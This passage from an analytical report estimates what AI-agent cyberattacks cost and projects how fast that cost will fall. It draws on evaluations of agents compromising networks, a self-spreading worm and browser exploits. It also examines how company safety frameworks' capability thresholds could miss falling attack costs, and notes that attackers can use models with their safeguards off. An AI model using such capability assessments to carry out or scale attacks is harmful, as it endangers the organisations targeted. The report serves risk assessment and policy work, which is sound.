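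That advice is sound, but the figure of 2 to 2.5 does not apply to every attack on many targets. The test used one agent to search all the sites, so it did not measure many agents working in parallel. An attacker could use an ordinary script to list the sites and then assign a separate agent to each, which might avoid much of the extra cost. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may set priorities better. The costs also exclude building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone to supervise it.

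News coverage suggested a larger saving than the test supports. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) compares less than $50 of model usage with nearly $100,000 for people to do the same work. The bounties that Wiz Research and Irregular list for the original flaws total $92,300, including $12,000 for the one the models failed to find. If Fortune's figure for human work comes from those bounties, it measures what companies paid for the reports rather than what the work cost.

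Guan and colleagues come closer to measuring a spreading attack. They released their worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common weaknesses, and let it run for seven days without help. Over 15 runs, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. That is about one new copy every eight hours, far slower than the PaperCut campaign. But the worm generated a separate attack for each machine, using a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

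The paper describes the 23.1 machines exploited as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified. The choice of denominator makes little difference here, but it would matter much more on a network where most machines were secure. The worm made no attempt to hide, so the test does not measure how far it would spread before defenders noticed.

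*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep their access after a break-in. In its 65 tasks with more than one machine, it records access to at least one target separately from access to all of them. Agents that installed their software on one machine often could not keep access to every machine, and their ranking changed with how the machines were connected. Evaluators therefore cannot safely predict success across a group from success on one machine. However, these tasks involve short chains of machines, not hundreds of unrelated organisations.

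### A simple test of scale

An evaluator could measure the missing quantities with 200 small, isolated servers, made up of ten copies each of 20 different set-ups. Half of the set-ups would have no usable flaw, so the agent would have to decide where to spend its effort. The agent would attack 20 servers in one run, one of each set-up, and all 200 in another. It would start each run with no memory of earlier runs.

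The two bills are enough to separate the fixed cost from the marginal cost. If the run with 20 servers costs $240 and the run with 200 costs $600, then

$$m = \frac{600 - 240}{200 - 20} = 2, \qquad F = 240 - 20 \times 2 = 200$$

These figures cover model usage and exclude the cost of building the agent. By the simple formula, a third run with 100 servers should cost about $400. If it costs much more or less, the marginal cost changes with the number of targets and the formula will give misleading estimates.

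To find out what the agents contribute, the evaluator could repeat the test in three ways:

- People prepare a script in advance, and no agent takes part.
- An agent writes the script, which then attacks all the servers without further help.
- An agent works on each server separately and can change its approach.

Comparing the first two results shows how much AI helps with preparation, and comparing the last two shows how much it helps during the attack. In every version, the evaluator should record how many servers are under attack at each moment, when each one is compromised, and each human decision and how many minutes it takes. One version should allow only one operator, because instant approvals would hide how much the attack is limited by human attention.

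Another version could measure the effect of shared defences. Half of the servers would share one filter, which starts blocking the attack on all of them one hour after it first raises an alarm. The evaluator can then compare how many of these servers the attacker compromises with how many it compromises when each server has its own filter.

Copies of the same set-up, like repeated attempts at one puzzle, are not independent cases, so the confidence interval should be based on the number of set-ups. If 200 servers are split evenly among 20 set-ups, and the agent breaks into every copy of ten set-ups and no copy of the other ten, its success rate is 50%. Treating all 200 servers as independent would give a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%, but using the 20 set-ups gives an interval of 27% to 73%.

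## Projecting how fast the cost of a given attack will fall

A measured cost goes out of date quickly, so readers often want to know what the same attack will cost in a year. That projection only makes sense if three things stay fixed: the task, the attacker's desired chance of success, and the test conditions, such as the agent's starting access and whether anyone is defending the network. In AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra effectively started inside the network, and taking it over typically cost $168. If a newer model started outside and took over the network for $168, the cost would look unchanged even though the task was harder.

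### Three changes that multiply

The expected cost per success depends on the average price per token $u$, the average number of tokens per attempt $T$ and the success rate per attempt $p$:

$$E = \frac{uT}{p}$$

The table shows an invented attack in two successive years.

| | This year | Next year | Cost falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $1 | 2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10 million | 5 million | 2 |
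| Success rate | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Expected cost per success | $100 | $10 | 10 |

Together, these three modest changes make the attack ten times cheaper. For an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success, the cost would fall slightly more, from $280 this year (14 attempts at $20) to $25 next year (five attempts at $5).

Raising an attack's success rate lowers its cost only until the attack works every time. If an attack already works half the time, better reliability can at most halve its cost. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run it completed on Zero Energy, so the cost there can fall much further only if tokens become cheaper or the attack needs fewer of them.

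Price and token use also affect each other, because a more expensive model may need fewer tokens. A forecaster who multiplies the fastest fall in price from one study by the fastest fall in token use from another could assume a combination that no model on sale offers.

### The falling price of old abilities

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six benchmarks over about three years. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

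Each of these trends is based on only a few models. The GPT-4 trend uses six, whose prices fell from $37.50 to $0.12 per million tokens between March 2023 and December 2024. Those two prices imply a fall by a factor of about 27 a year, while the line fitted through all six gives a factor of 40. The price of matching GPT-4o on the same questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, across four models. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of more than 1,000 in a year, but the data cover only seven months. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest falls will continue, because they all come from the last year of its data.

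The study also covers only the price per token. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but generates five times as many tokens for the same task, the cost of the task falls only by half.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) avoid this problem by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They used the lowest price offered for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

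| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

These falls are far smaller than most of Epoch AI's. Gundlach and colleagues say this is because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, leave out the market's earliest years, and have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. They also cite Erol and colleagues, who found that cost-of-pass, the expected cost per success, fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 a year on another.

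The evidence is weakest for software repair, the benchmark most like hacking because it also involves running commands over many turns. Its interval includes 0.7, which would mean that the cost rose by almost half each year. Gundlach and colleagues also had no historical prices for cached tokens, so they used current ones. This could affect the estimate because cached input makes up much of an agent's bill.

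For the science questions, they split the fall into three causes. Prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year across all models but 4.6 for open-weight models, and they attribute the difference to competition squeezing the profits of closed providers. The 4.6 is roughly the product of a factor of about 1.4 from better hardware and 3.2 from better algorithms, which include better training data and more efficient model designs.

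The rate also depends on how difficult the task is for current models. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest scores on the science questions, but by a factor of only 1.7 among those with the lowest. If attacks behave similarly, one that only the newest models can carry out will become cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly later. A constant annual rate would then understate the fall in the first year if it was measured late, or overstate the fall in the third year if it was measured early.

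### The rising price of the frontier

Over the same period, the cost of getting the best available score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can hold at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

Over time, attackers pay less to attack the same target but more to attempt something that no model could do a year earlier. The cost of breaking into Zero Energy may therefore collapse while the cost of the hardest attack that AI can manage rises. A chart of what evaluators spend on their hardest test would show the rising cost, and readers could easily mistake it for evidence that AI attacks are becoming more expensive.

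Progress is also slower for attackers whose budgets don't grow. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the science benchmark constant, scores improved at about half the usual rate. The slowdown was much smaller for mathematics and software repair.

Work from 2026 has not overturned these estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the figure of 3.2 times a year for algorithms (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, looks at token prices without holding performance fixed. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, a fall of only 1.9 and 1.6 times a year, respectively. Attackers can save much more by moving to a cheaper class once it becomes good enough for the job.

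Token use can fall quickly too. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post retelling a finding from Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems. The older model, o4-mini, generated 43 million tokens. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 generated 5 million, so it would have cost slightly less even at eight times the price per token.

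### Fewer tokens per exploit

The best evidence on token use in attacks comes from SCONE-bench, the smart-contract benchmark described earlier. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens used in a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, in about six months. They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same computing budget.

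Their page gives other figures for what appears to be the same trend, and converting the figures to annual rates makes the differences between them large.

| Published fall in tokens | Equivalent annual fall |
|---|---|
| 70.2% over four generations | 11 times |
| 65.8% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | 9 times |
| 22% every two months | 4 times |

The 22% is an average over generations, so it may not exactly match the fall in the median. But four generations have only three steps between them, and three falls of 22% compound to 53%, well short of 70%. Unless the raw data resolve the discrepancy, a forecaster should use the whole range, from 4 to 11 times a year.

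The measurement also counts only successful exploits, but a budget must cover failed attempts too. The claim of 3.4 times as many exploits therefore holds only if failed attempts became cheaper at the same pace and the success rate stayed the same. Over a year, the share of recent contracts that agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, so the true gain was probably larger than 3.4 times. Newer models also succeed on harder contracts, which probably need more tokens, so the median would fall less than the number of tokens needed for any single contract.

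Xiao and colleagues estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters by four. This is good enough to compare similar models, but it doesn't show how many tokens were cached, so nobody can convert the 70% into an exact saving in dollars.

### Why two comparisons gave 2.5 and 45

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed models that had similar scores on its short attack tasks. It averaged cost only over tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on the cost, given earlier, of a 100-million-token run with each model.

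| | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model's cost per task | $15.17 | $12.50 |
| Open-weight model's cost per task | $6.12 | $0.28 |
| How many times cheaper per task | 2.5 | 45 |
| How many times cheaper per token | 1.8 | 71 |
| Tokens used, relative to the closed model | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Nearly all the difference between 2.5 and 45 comes from token prices. GLM-5.2 seems to have used about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, which added to its small price advantage. DeepSeek V4-Pro seems to have used more tokens than Opus 4.5, but its tokens were so cheap that this hardly mattered.

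The split is approximate because it assumes the short tasks had the same mix of new, cached and output tokens as the long runs. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices for the open-weight models, although it ran them through other companies.

The comparison includes only tasks that both models always solve, so the ratio reflects only price and token use. It leaves out harder tasks, where an open-weight model may fail more often. If Opus 4.5 always solved a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved it in only 2% of attempts, DeepSeek's 45-fold cost advantage would disappear, assuming each model's cost per attempt stayed the same. GLM-5.2 would lose its smaller advantage over Opus 4.6 if its success rate fell below about 40%.

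The ratio is meaningless for the hardest attacks. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro has completed the 32-step network takeover in The Last Ones at any price yet measured. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Neither ratio is an annual trend. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6, and a 2.5-fold fall in cost every four months would compound to about 15-fold a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5, and the same calculation gives about 9,000-fold a year. The second result is absurd because the saving came from switching to a much cheaper supplier, which an attacker can do only once.

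### A projection from $168

If the cost falls by a factor of $k$ every year, a compromise that costs $C_0$ today will cost

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{k^t}$$

after $t$ years. The table starts from $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of breaking into Zero Energy. The range in brackets starts from the roughly $50 that Thesis9 gives for the fastest run and from $216, the upper estimate calculated earlier.

| Annual fall | After six months | After one year | After two years |
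|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | $84 ($25–$108) | $42 ($13–$54) | $10.50 ($3–$14) |
| 10 times | $53 ($16–$68) | $17 ($5–$22) | $1.70 ($0.50–$2.20) |
| 50 times | $24 ($7–$31) | $3.40 ($1–$4.30) | $0.07 ($0.02–$0.09) |

A fourfold fall in cost per year is close to the slowest reading of the SCONE-bench trend and to the estimate for software repair. A tenfold fall is close to the fastest reading of SCONE-bench and to the estimate for mathematics. A fiftyfold fall is a high estimate, a little above Epoch AI's figure for matching GPT-4 and above the fastest group in *The Price of Progress*. The tenfold rate seems the most reasonable for the first year, but the evidence is too limited to rule out the others.

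The starting costs differ by a factor of about four. After about seven months, the difference between the slowest and fastest annual rates of decline creates an equally large gap in projected cost. After two years, the slowest rate gives a cost more than 150 times that of the fastest. Repeating the Zero Energy test would narrow the uncertainty about the starting cost, but only tests of later models can narrow the uncertainty about the rate.

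The seven cents in the bottom row covers only tokens, so it is not a realistic total. Other costs may fall slowly or not at all. Ten minutes of supervision at $15 an hour costs $2.50, and hosting an agent for 15.4 hours at eight cents an hour costs about $1.23. With those added, the total would fall from about $172 to $3.80 in two years, a 45-fold drop compared with 2,500-fold for tokens alone.

Projecting a date can be more useful than projecting a cost. An amateur with $1,000 can pay for five compromises at $168 each. To pay for a hundred, the amateur needs the cost to fall to $10 each, which would take about two years if it falls by a factor of 4 each year, 15 months at a factor of 10 and nine months at a factor of 50. A defender who has to replace old equipment before then can plan around nine months to two years more easily than around a range of dollar amounts.

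### The delay before open-weight models catch up

The projection assumes that the attacker can use a model with its safeguards off. For most people, that will be possible only when an open-weight model becomes as capable as today's best closed models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on longer attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier.

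Epoch AI found a similar delay with a different method, an index that combines several cybersecurity benchmarks (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) warns that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

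The delay for general ability is shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists it as four months on average in May 2026, so a forecast for cyberattacks that uses the general figure could be two or three months too early.

With its July estimate, AISI warned that open-weight models might take much longer to match the newest closed models than they had taken to match earlier ones. Closed models had made some of their largest jumps in April, and the open-weight models tested by July had matched only the closed models from before those jumps. A joint test that month by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave the warning some support. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well below the newest closed models.

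Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the gap has stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October and its weights in November. On three new ranges, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model could complete Zero Energy.

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on one range and 1 of 10 on a harder version. If failures cost as much as successes, the expected cost per success would be about $140 on the easier range and $420 on the harder one. Failed runs often last longer, so both figures are probably too low.

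An open-weight model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities would arrive between April and July 2027 if it lagged by 4 to 7 months, counting from December 2026, when AISI published the Zero Energy results. By then, the $168 cost would have fallen to between $75 and $106 if prices fell by a factor of 4 a year, or to between $17 and $46 if they fell by a factor of 50. Dividing these figures by 45 to allow for a cheap open-weight model would count the same saving twice, because the price studies already include such models.

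For an attacker whom safeguards have kept out, the arrival of the model matters far more than whether the cost is $17 or $106. The first open-weight models to succeed may also do so unreliably, as Kimi did, so the expected cost could start well above these figures before it falls.

### Objections to the projection

Providers may be selling tokens below cost to win customers, in which case prices will eventually rise. A single increase would delay the projected fall in cost but not end it. If prices doubled once, the delay would be six months if costs were falling by a factor of 4 a year, and less than four months if they were falling by a factor of 10. Open-weight models offer a partial check on the effect of pricing, because many companies compete to host them and few can afford to lose money on every token for long. On the science questions, the cost of using open-weight models fell almost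 as fast as the cost for all models. On the mathematics test, it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, compared with 11.7 for all models, so shrinking profits or growing subsidies could account for a factor of about 2.5 in the overall yearly fall.

A shortage of chips would also push up the price of tokens, but not the number an attack needs. Without any hardware improvement, the estimated rate for the science questions would drop from 5.3 to 3.7 times a year. The supply of chips is still growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new computing capacity for AI is doubling every nine months. Demand could grow faster, and a forecaster who expects this should use the slowest of the three rates.

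The objection about patches is more serious, because real targets change. If new defences double the cost of an attack each year while AI makes it ten times cheaper, the cost falls only fivefold a year. If a patch closes the only way in that an agent can find, the old trend can't be used to predict what the next attack will cost. A projection for Zero Energy therefore applies to networks that stay as they are, which in practice are the ones nobody maintains.

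A security fix can also help attackers if it becomes public before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that were at this stage. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same exploits would cost about $100 each a year later, but by then most users would have updated. For a target like this, the useful projection is the cost of exploiting whichever fix is newest.

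Published benchmarks can make progress look faster than it is. A model that saw the solution during training will need fewer tokens and succeed more often, without being better at attacking something new. Xiao and colleagues reduced this risk by using contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, but those contracts may appear in later models' training data. An evaluator can keep some tasks private, or write new ones each year and run the old models on them too. Writing new tasks works only while the old models remain available, so keeping tasks private is safer.

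The trends for cyberattacks have very few data points, and this is the hardest objection to answer. SCONE-bench provides four models from one company, and AISI's comparison provides two pairs. Suppose an evaluator measures a fall of 3.4 times over six months, and each of the two costs could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The true fall could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 7.7 times, which is equivalent to 2 to almost 60 times a year. That range covers all three rows of the projection, even though the error in each measurement is modest.

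More frequent tests over a longer period would improve projections most. An evaluator with results from several models can also use the older models' results to predict what the attack costs with the newest one, then compare the prediction with the measured cost. If the prediction is off by a factor of three, a forecast for next year needs a range at least that wide.

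## Reporting the figures and using them in safety decisions

New tests improve a projection only if evaluators can compare them with earlier tests. That comparison requires enough published detail to recalculate each result. The table lists twelve items to publish for every measured attack, with example entries from an invented evaluation.

| Item | Invented evaluation | Possible mistake without it |
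|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | Take over a simulated company network, starting with an employee's password | Assuming that the cost includes the first break-in |
| Model and date | Exact model version, agent software and settings; 1 December 2026 | Applying the cost to a later version |
| Attempts | 40 | Trusting a 20% success rate that could be one success in five |
| Successes | 8 confirmed by an automatic check; the agent claimed 12 | Counting false claims, which lowers the cost per success from $75 to $50 |
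| Refusals | 10 | Blaming the agent's skill; it succeeded in 27% of the attempts it did not refuse |
| Budget | $30 per attempt; 12 failures reached it | Treating 20% as the most the agent can achieve |
| Tokens | 80 million new input, 1.2 billion cached input, 20 million output | Charging full price for all input, which gives a bill of $2,760 instead of $600 |
| Price basis | List prices per million tokens: $2, $0.20 and $10 | Comparing the result with one that uses discounted prices |
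| Clock | From the first command to administrator's control; successes took 1.5 to 5 hours | Comparing it with a time that starts when a patch comes out |
| Human help | 800 minutes spent approving commands | Missing $25 per success at $15 an hour, or $100 at $60 an hour |
| Defences | Automatic protection but no security team; 6 of the 8 successes set off an alarm | Expecting the same cost against a team that stops every attack it notices, where it could reach $300 |
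| Uncertainty | Success rate of 9% to 36% (95% interval), so a cost per success of $42 to $166 | Treating $75 as exact |

Anyone can check the main result from the tokens, prices and successes:

$$\frac{80 \times 2 + 1{,}200 \times 0.20 + 20 \times 10}{8} = \frac{600}{8} = 75$$

The uncertainty interval covers only this network, because all 40 attempts attacked copies of it.

A news story or summary has no room for all twelve items, but it should at least give the cost per success with its uncertainty interval, the level of access at the start, the defences in place and the date of the prices. If a model never succeeds, Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping, including on tools and people to help the model.

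### What laboratories publish

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they release with a new model. Irregular named two early exceptions that reported cost. The GPT-5.2 update gave the expected cost per success on Irregular's own challenges. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card gave the success rate and the average cost of a trial on a benchmark called CyberGym, which readers can use to calculate the expected cost per success.

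Later cards contain more about budgets and time but don't consistently give prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots success on some cyber benchmarks against output tokens. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. Readers can't calculate the cost of either run without the number of input tokens, which can cost far more in total than the output, as they did for Mako. In the invented evaluation, output accounts for only a third of the cost.

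OpenAI also gives clock times for attacks on real software. Astra took 29 hours to build a working exploit for a browser, but the experts supervising the test found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release, for a total of 41 hours. Quoting only the 29 or the 12 hours would be misleading. Astra could also use up to 64 subagents at once, so 41 hours could mean anything from 41 agent-hours to more than 2,600.

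The only cost comparison in the card's cyber text comes from Irregular, which estimated that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, "assuming identical per-token pricing". But according to Falcon Internet, Astra costs 2.5 times as much as Sol for both input and output tokens. At those prices, a solution with Astra costs about 83% as much as one with Sol, which removes most of the saving. The estimate may also exclude failed attempts, because Irregular's own account describes the saving as applying to "successful runs".

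Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives clear counts of attempts and successes. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits in 250 trials on an old version of Firefox without some of the browser's defences. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, with a limit of 300 turns per run. In half of those runs, the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early, which counts as help even though no person gave it.

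The card reports that the new models matched or beat Claude Fable 5 on coding at roughly half the cost per task, but it gives no dollar costs for the cyber tests. Anthropic can evidently measure cost per task, so it probably left those figures out by choice or habit rather than because they were difficult to produce.

Results from the same benchmark may not be comparable if developers set different limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both used ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks based on known flaws. OpenAI limited tokens but not time, while Anthropic limited each attempt to two or six hours. A model that writes quickly but uses many tokens would look better under Anthropic's rules than under OpenAI's.

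Google's public verdicts can be even harder to convert into a price. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, Google reported in Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card that the model had reached the company's "alert threshold" for cyber but not its critical level. Readers can't work out from that classification what an attack using the model would cost.

### How safety frameworks treat cost

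The large AI companies have published frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and specify what extra protection a model needs once it reaches one. In August 2026, for example, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest cyber level, it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

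A model reaches that level, called Critical, if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which includes a price. It meets the first if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no person involved. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Anthropic sorts models into two tiers by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people for large operations. A Tier 2 model works entirely by itself and develops new methods. Neither definition includes cost. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1.

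The criterion in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is instead whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how many attacks happen as well as how bad each one is, so a model that makes attacks cheaper could meet this criterion. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, Google DeepMind says that AI could lower attackers' costs and so raise the risk of attacks at greater scale.

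Suppose an old model breaks into a company network in 10% of attempts, at $10,000 an attempt, so a success costs $100,000. A new model also succeeds in 10% of attempts, but each costs $100, so a success costs $1,000. Irregular uses the same fall in cost as an example of a real change in risk. An amateur with $1,000 could not afford a single attempt with the old model, but can make ten with the new one and has a 65% chance of getting in. A criminal group with $1 million could expect ten successes with the old model and a thousand with the new one.

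| Threshold | Would the fall in cost register? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Probably not as a change, because the old model would already qualify |
| OpenAI's Critical | No |
| Anthropic's Tier 2 | No |
| Google's cyber uplift level 1 | Yes in principle, if Google reassesses the model |

In the first row, High is OpenAI's level below Critical, and its definition comes closest to including cost. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all three companies, reprints the definition. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Money can be such a bottleneck, but the old model already automated the attack, so it would probably have reached High despite its higher price.

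Google's framework has a different gap, because a fall in cost may not trigger a reassessment. Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the case for accepting the risk. The framework doesn't say whether a hundredfold saving counts as better performance. If Google cut the price of an existing model, it would have no new version to assess, although it also monitors models after release.

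The result can also depend on the test budget. If the evaluator stops every attempt at $500, the old model, which needs the full $10,000, will never succeed. The new model will succeed 10% of the time and appear to have gained an ability, when it only does the same task for less money. Every test of ability therefore has a hidden price limit, the most the evaluator was willing to spend.

The Frontier Model Forum's summary of the industry consensus goes further than the companies' own definitions. It sets a critical threshold at the point where AI meaningfully reduces "the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need. The $99,000 saving clearly reduces the resources they need. But the Forum notes that companies have not agreed on how much help is "significant", so each must use its own judgement.

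A cost condition for cyberattacks would have precedent, since some thresholds already include cost or time. To meet Google's threshold for automating AI research, a model must be able to replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". To meet one of Meta's cyber thresholds, a model must be able to find and exploit serious flaws before defenders can find and patch them.

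### Whether a threshold should name a price

The main argument for reporting a price is that it connects a test result to what attackers can afford. For example, a company could require stronger safeguards once a model can break into a specified kind of network for less than $1,000, the budget of an amateur on the RAND scale. Irregular recommends adding a margin because attackers may have better agents than the evaluator. With a tenfold margin, the rule would apply once the measured cost fell below $10,000. The margin would give about a year's warning if costs fell by a factor of 10 a year, but only about seven months if they fell by a factor of 50.

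A number would also make decisions easier to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its new model had not reached the higher threshold for biological weapons, but asked what result would have counted as reaching it. It is also unclear what result would reach a cyber threshold, partly because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". A rule could avoid this ambiguity by naming reference networks and a cost for breaking into each.

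Critics can object that falling prices would soon make such a rule obsolete. Anthropic priced Claude Mythos 5 at less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a further cut of a fifth. An attack that cost $2,500 in tokens with Mythos Preview would now cost less than $1,000, even if it needed as many tokens.

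The objection is a good reason to recalculate costs after every price change, but it is partly mistaken. An amateur with $1,000 is more dangerous once the attack costs less than that, so the rule would be working as intended. But the rule loses its value once freely available models can carry out the same attack for less than the limit, because restricting one more model would then prevent little. Anthropic (2026) similarly suggests that laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute may later need a threshold based on ability, because dangerous models may take less compute to train.

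A rule could instead apply when the cost of an attack falls by a large factor, such as ten. Comparing each model only with the one before it would miss gradual change. Five releases that each cut the cost by a factor of 2.5 would make an attack almost a hundred times cheaper without triggering the rule. The comparison should therefore use a fixed starting point, as Google does by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

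A developer could also influence the result through its choice of budget. In the earlier invented example of 100 attempts at one task, a success cost about $19 with a limit of $4 per attempt and $78 with a limit of $32. If the threshold were $50, the developer could stay above it by choosing the $32 limit. Using fast-mode prices or leaving out cached prices would also raise the reported cost. The rule should use the lowest cost found across several limits, at list prices for the standard service, and an outside evaluator should run the test.

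Cost should be an additional trigger, not a replacement for thresholds based on ability. A state agency could already afford the attack at $100,000, so the fall to $1,000 changes little for it. A model that can do something no earlier model could may be dangerous even if using it is expensive.

Publishing costs might also show criminals which attacks offer the best value. The risk is greatest for a list of named products with a price beside each, especially while the flaws remain unpatched. It is much smaller for a simulated network or a broad class of software. OpenAI published how long Astra took to attack the browser but withheld the product's name, its detailed configuration and the method. It could have published the cost while withholding the same details. For a more sensitive target, a company could publish only a range, such as $100 to $1,000, and give the full figures to the software's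 maker and government evaluators.
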